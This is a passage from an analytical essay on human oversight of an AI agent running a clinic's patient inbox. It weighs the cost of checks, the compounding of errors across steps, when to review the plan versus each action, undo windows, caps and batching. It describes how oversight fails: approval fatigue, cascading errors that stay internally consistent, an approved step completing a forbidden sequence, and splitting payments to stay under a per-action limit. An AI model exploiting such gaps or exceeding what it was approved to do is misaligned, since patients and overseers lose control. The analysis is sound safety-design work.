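| Renew at the same dose | Sample (−$0.70, −$0.46) | After ($0.03, $0.20) | After ($1.10, $1.16) |
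| Change the dose | Before ($7.00, $1.50) | Before ($25.33, $10.67) | Before ($52.00, $24.00) |

Checking every booking costs more than it saves at any of these catch rates, while checking dose changes beforehand is worth the money at all of them. Whether the other three steps are worth checking depends on how good the reviewer is. With the weakest reviewer, the clinic would do better to send the replies unchecked, even though one in 25 contains an error, and spend the money on finding a better way to check them. Putting the date of the last potassium test next to each renewal, as the Mayo display does, would raise the catch rate and shorten the check.

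Where full review doesn't pay, "sample" is better than "none" only because it can reveal that the system has broken down. Suppose an update sends half of the clinic's 100 daily bookings to the wrong building, and complaints would reveal the fault after five working days. A clerk who checks five bookings a day and notices a third of the errors has a 60% chance of finding the fault each day, and on average finds it in under two days. That saves about $3,100. When there is no such fault, the checks cost about $400 a year more than they recover, so the clinic should sample bookings if it expects such a fault more often than about once in eight years, and otherwise check none.

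The size of the losses matters as much as the catch rate. If a reviewer catches a third of errors, checking replies before they are sent pays only when the average faulty reply does more than $135 of damage. For renewals, review beforehand is worth more than review afterwards once an error costs more than $900, as wrongly renewing a blood thinner easily could.

The table omits a better option for the dose change. Prior review is the best of the four arrangements, but a reviewer catches only a third of the errors. Each dose change then costs the clinic about $75, including the loss from missed errors, the check and the wait, or $48 with the best reviewer. If the physician instead decided the dose without a recommendation, took five minutes, and erred 0.5% of the time, each change would cost about $42. On these numbers, the agent should collect the blood-pressure readings and test results and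 leave the choice to the physician. Utah similarly barred Doctronic's software from changing a treatment.

### Errors across a chain of steps

If each step has an independent chance p of going wrong, the chance of at least one error in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per step, this chance is 18% for 20 steps and just over 50% for 69. In the inbox example, no step fails more than 4% of the time, but about 10% of messages would have at least one error.

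That 10% is a poor guide to where to put a reviewer. Most of the errors are in replies and bookings, but the dose change accounts for $100 of the $123 that the agent's errors would cost per message without review. A clinic that placed its checks where errors are most frequent would miss most of that cost.

The formula also assumes that one mistake does not make the next more likely, and that agents never correct themselves. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes both assumptions in its derivation but finds that real models depart from them. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from a first error. Those agents were far less reliable than the ones in the clinic example, but the same pattern would matter there too.

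Evidence is mixed on whether AI systems fail more often on long tasks than they would if errors were independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of different lengths. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If errors were independent, it would succeed on 33% of tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. The paper attributes such gaps to errors that cause further errors. However, the average across all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, whereas the same calculation would predict a fall to about 34%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independence "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law" and suggests that long runs tend either to end well or to derail completely.

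When one error leads to others, a reviewer may not find it by comparing the agent's outputs with each other. Suppose the patient wrote "I stopped the tablets two weeks ago because of the cough", and the agent missed it. The reply, the renewal and the higher dose would all be wrong but consistent, so a physician who compared the renewal with the reply would notice nothing amiss. The physician would have to read the patient's own message to find the mistake, so any later check needs to show that message and not the agent's summary of it.

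A reviewer who approves one step can also miss the next. For example, a physician might approve a reply that says "we will adjust your treatment", expecting to discuss the change at the visit, and the agent might then double the dose. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses the general problem of an allowed action completing a forbidden sequence. It proposes an approval screen that links the earlier steps to the request and shows their combined consequence. A simpler precaution is to tie each approval to an exact action, such as prescribing 30 tablets of lisinopril at 20 milligrams each, and to make the approval lapse if the agent changes any detail.

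### Every step, the plan, or the last safe moment

Checking the plan is appealing because the person can correct mistakes at the start, when that is easy. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5, now an old model. In a simulation, the assistant handled six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Some participants could edit its plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest watched.

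| What participants could do | Average plan quality (1 to 5) | Tasks with a correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.8 | 54% |
| Correct each action | 3.8 | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 3.6 | 47% |
| Both | 3.7 | 56% |

None of the overall differences in correct results was statistically significant, but effects in individual tasks cancel out in the averages. In a currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, so the assistant always missed one of them. Editing the plan raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. In an alarm task, the plan was already right, but people who had been asked to improve it made false corrections, which helped to lower the success rate from 95% with no user involvement to 75%.

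Participants also had trouble telling good plans from bad. On the three tasks with flawed plans, they correctly judged whether to trust the plan between 3% and 27% of the time, depending on the task and the group. The flawed plans looked fine because they were neatly numbered and covered most of what the task required. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, but a willingness to reject plans would have helped these participants only if they had rejected the flawed ones.

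Correcting actions during execution made a clear difference in only one of the six tasks. In that task, the assistant tended to choose a trip that did not match the request, and people who could step in raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a design guide, cites the experiment in recommending automatic planning with human involvement in execution for many critical systems, but one task is weak evidence for that. The result does fit the idea that people judge a concrete action, such as booking a particular hotel on a particular date, more easily than a general intention. However, participants could not return to the plan once execution had begun, which limited what they could fix by correcting actions.

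Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked instead for the best moments to interrupt an agent's run. They first watched eight people use agents. When a result was wrong, people usually read from the beginning until they found the first error, corrected it, and waited for the agent to redo everything after it. If people check only at the end, an early error therefore means redoing most of the run. Checking after every step avoids this, but one participant would rather have done the task themselves than check that often.

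For each possible checkpoint, their method adds the time the check takes to the expected time for finding and correcting any error made since the last checkpoint and redoing the affected work. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest total expected time. That schedule places checks close together where steps are unreliable and uses one check for several reliable steps.

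In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents on tasks of eight to 16 steps. They finished in 229 seconds on average with scheduled checks, 13.5% faster than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Scheduled checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. The experiment did not include a group that checked every step, and participants could redo any mistake, so mistakes only lost them time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that high-stakes actions may need a compulsory check however accurate the agent is.

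In the inbox example, almost all the gain from review comes from the one compulsory check, on the dose change. At a catch rate of one-third, checking all five steps beforehand gains $26.01 per message and takes three and a half minutes. Checking only the dose change gains $25.33 and takes two minutes. The other four checks add 68 cents in total and could easily do harm. If four routine approvals in a row lower the catch rate for the dose change from one-third to 15%, the gain from checking all five steps falls to $7.68.

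A person checking the agent's plan would need a much higher catch rate to prevent as much loss as one checking the final order. Suppose half of the wrong dose changes are already visible in the plan, and the rest arise later, for instance when the agent enters 40 milligrams instead of 20. The person checking the plan would then need twice the catch rate. Plans are still worth reading because the patient or the physician may want something else entirely, and finding that out at the start saves the agent's work and everyone's time.

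The best design for the clinic probably combines the early and the late check. The agent sorts each message at once and passes urgent ones to a person. For a routine message, it books the visit, which is easy to cancel, and prepares everything else without sending it. The physician then sees the patient's own words, the reply, the renewal and the blood-pressure readings on one screen and decides the dose. Because the physician reads the message only once, the checks should take less time together than separately. If the tablets are about to run out, the clinic can let the renewal go ahead by itself.

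Some products already vary the kind of involvement this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes OpenAI's Operator, which asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for approval or hand control back so the person can change the details. Handing back control suits a dose change better, because a person who has to enter the number can't approve it without looking.

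### Undo windows, limits and batches

An undo window delays an action briefly so that someone can cancel it. Delaying a reply to a patient by ten minutes would do almost no harm, but it would also do little good if nobody looked at the reply during that time. A window is most useful when new information is likely to arrive before the action takes effect, such as a second message from the patient or a laboratory result, or when another program checks the action during the delay. Because the patient has a week's lisinopril tablets left, the clinic could hold the renewal until the end of the day without harming the patient.

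After the window closes, an action can be hard to undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents offered any way to roll back an action, and that ways of undoing outside effects such as payments were rarer still. Patil and colleagues give an example from email, where a program may not have the access it needs to restore a deleted message. The agent can be set up in advance to keep a copy of anything it deletes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) surveys newer tools, including one that holds outgoing actions in a queue until they pass a set of checks. Another records a compensating action for each remote change, which for a renewal would be a cancellation message to the pharmacy.

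Limiting what the agent may do reduces the loss from each error rather than the number of errors. If the agent may renew for 30 days but not 90, and the harm from a wrong renewal is proportional to the number of tablets, the loss per error falls from $400 to about $133. Checking each renewal afterwards would then prevent only 40 cents of loss for a dollar of effort, so the clinic could stop doing it. But there would be three times as many renewals, each with a chance that something goes wrong or that the patient runs out of tablets.

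A limit on each action is not enough. An agent that may spend up to $100 without approval can spend $9,900 in a hundred payments of $99. The clinic also needs a cap on the total, such as 50 renewals a night, after which the agent stops until someone has looked at them. If an update makes the agent misread every potassium result, the cap means that 50 patients get the wrong tablets instead of 500. It limits the harm even if no reviewer would have noticed the error in any single case.

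Batching makes the checks cheaper. A physician who goes through 20 renewals in one sitting doesn't have to interrupt other work 20 times. Suppose this halves the cost of checking a renewal afterwards, from $1.00 to 50 cents. If the physician still catches a third of the errors, the net gain rises from 20 cents to 70 cents per renewal. If the catch rate drops to 15%, the gain falls to 4 cents. The clinic is better off with batches only if the physician still catches more than about 19% of the errors.

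The catch rate may drop. The testers who approved coding commands caught fewer dangerous ones late in a session, and the developers' colleagues handled a doubled load mainly by approving more work without comment. The Singapore Consensus reports that Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of confirmation prompts. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants found errors harder to locate in long logs, and each check took 38% less time when it covered only the most recent steps. None of this work varied only the size of a batch, so the point at which a batch becomes too long is unknown.

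Batches help the reviewer by putting similar cases side by side, which can reveal a shared fault. One renewal with a missing potassium result looks like an oversight, but six in a row from the same laboratory suggest a broken connection. This is a reason to keep batches short and limited to one kind of action, with a few planted errors to measure the catch rate. Dose changes should stay out of the batch because their expected loss of $100 each justifies interrupting the reviewer.
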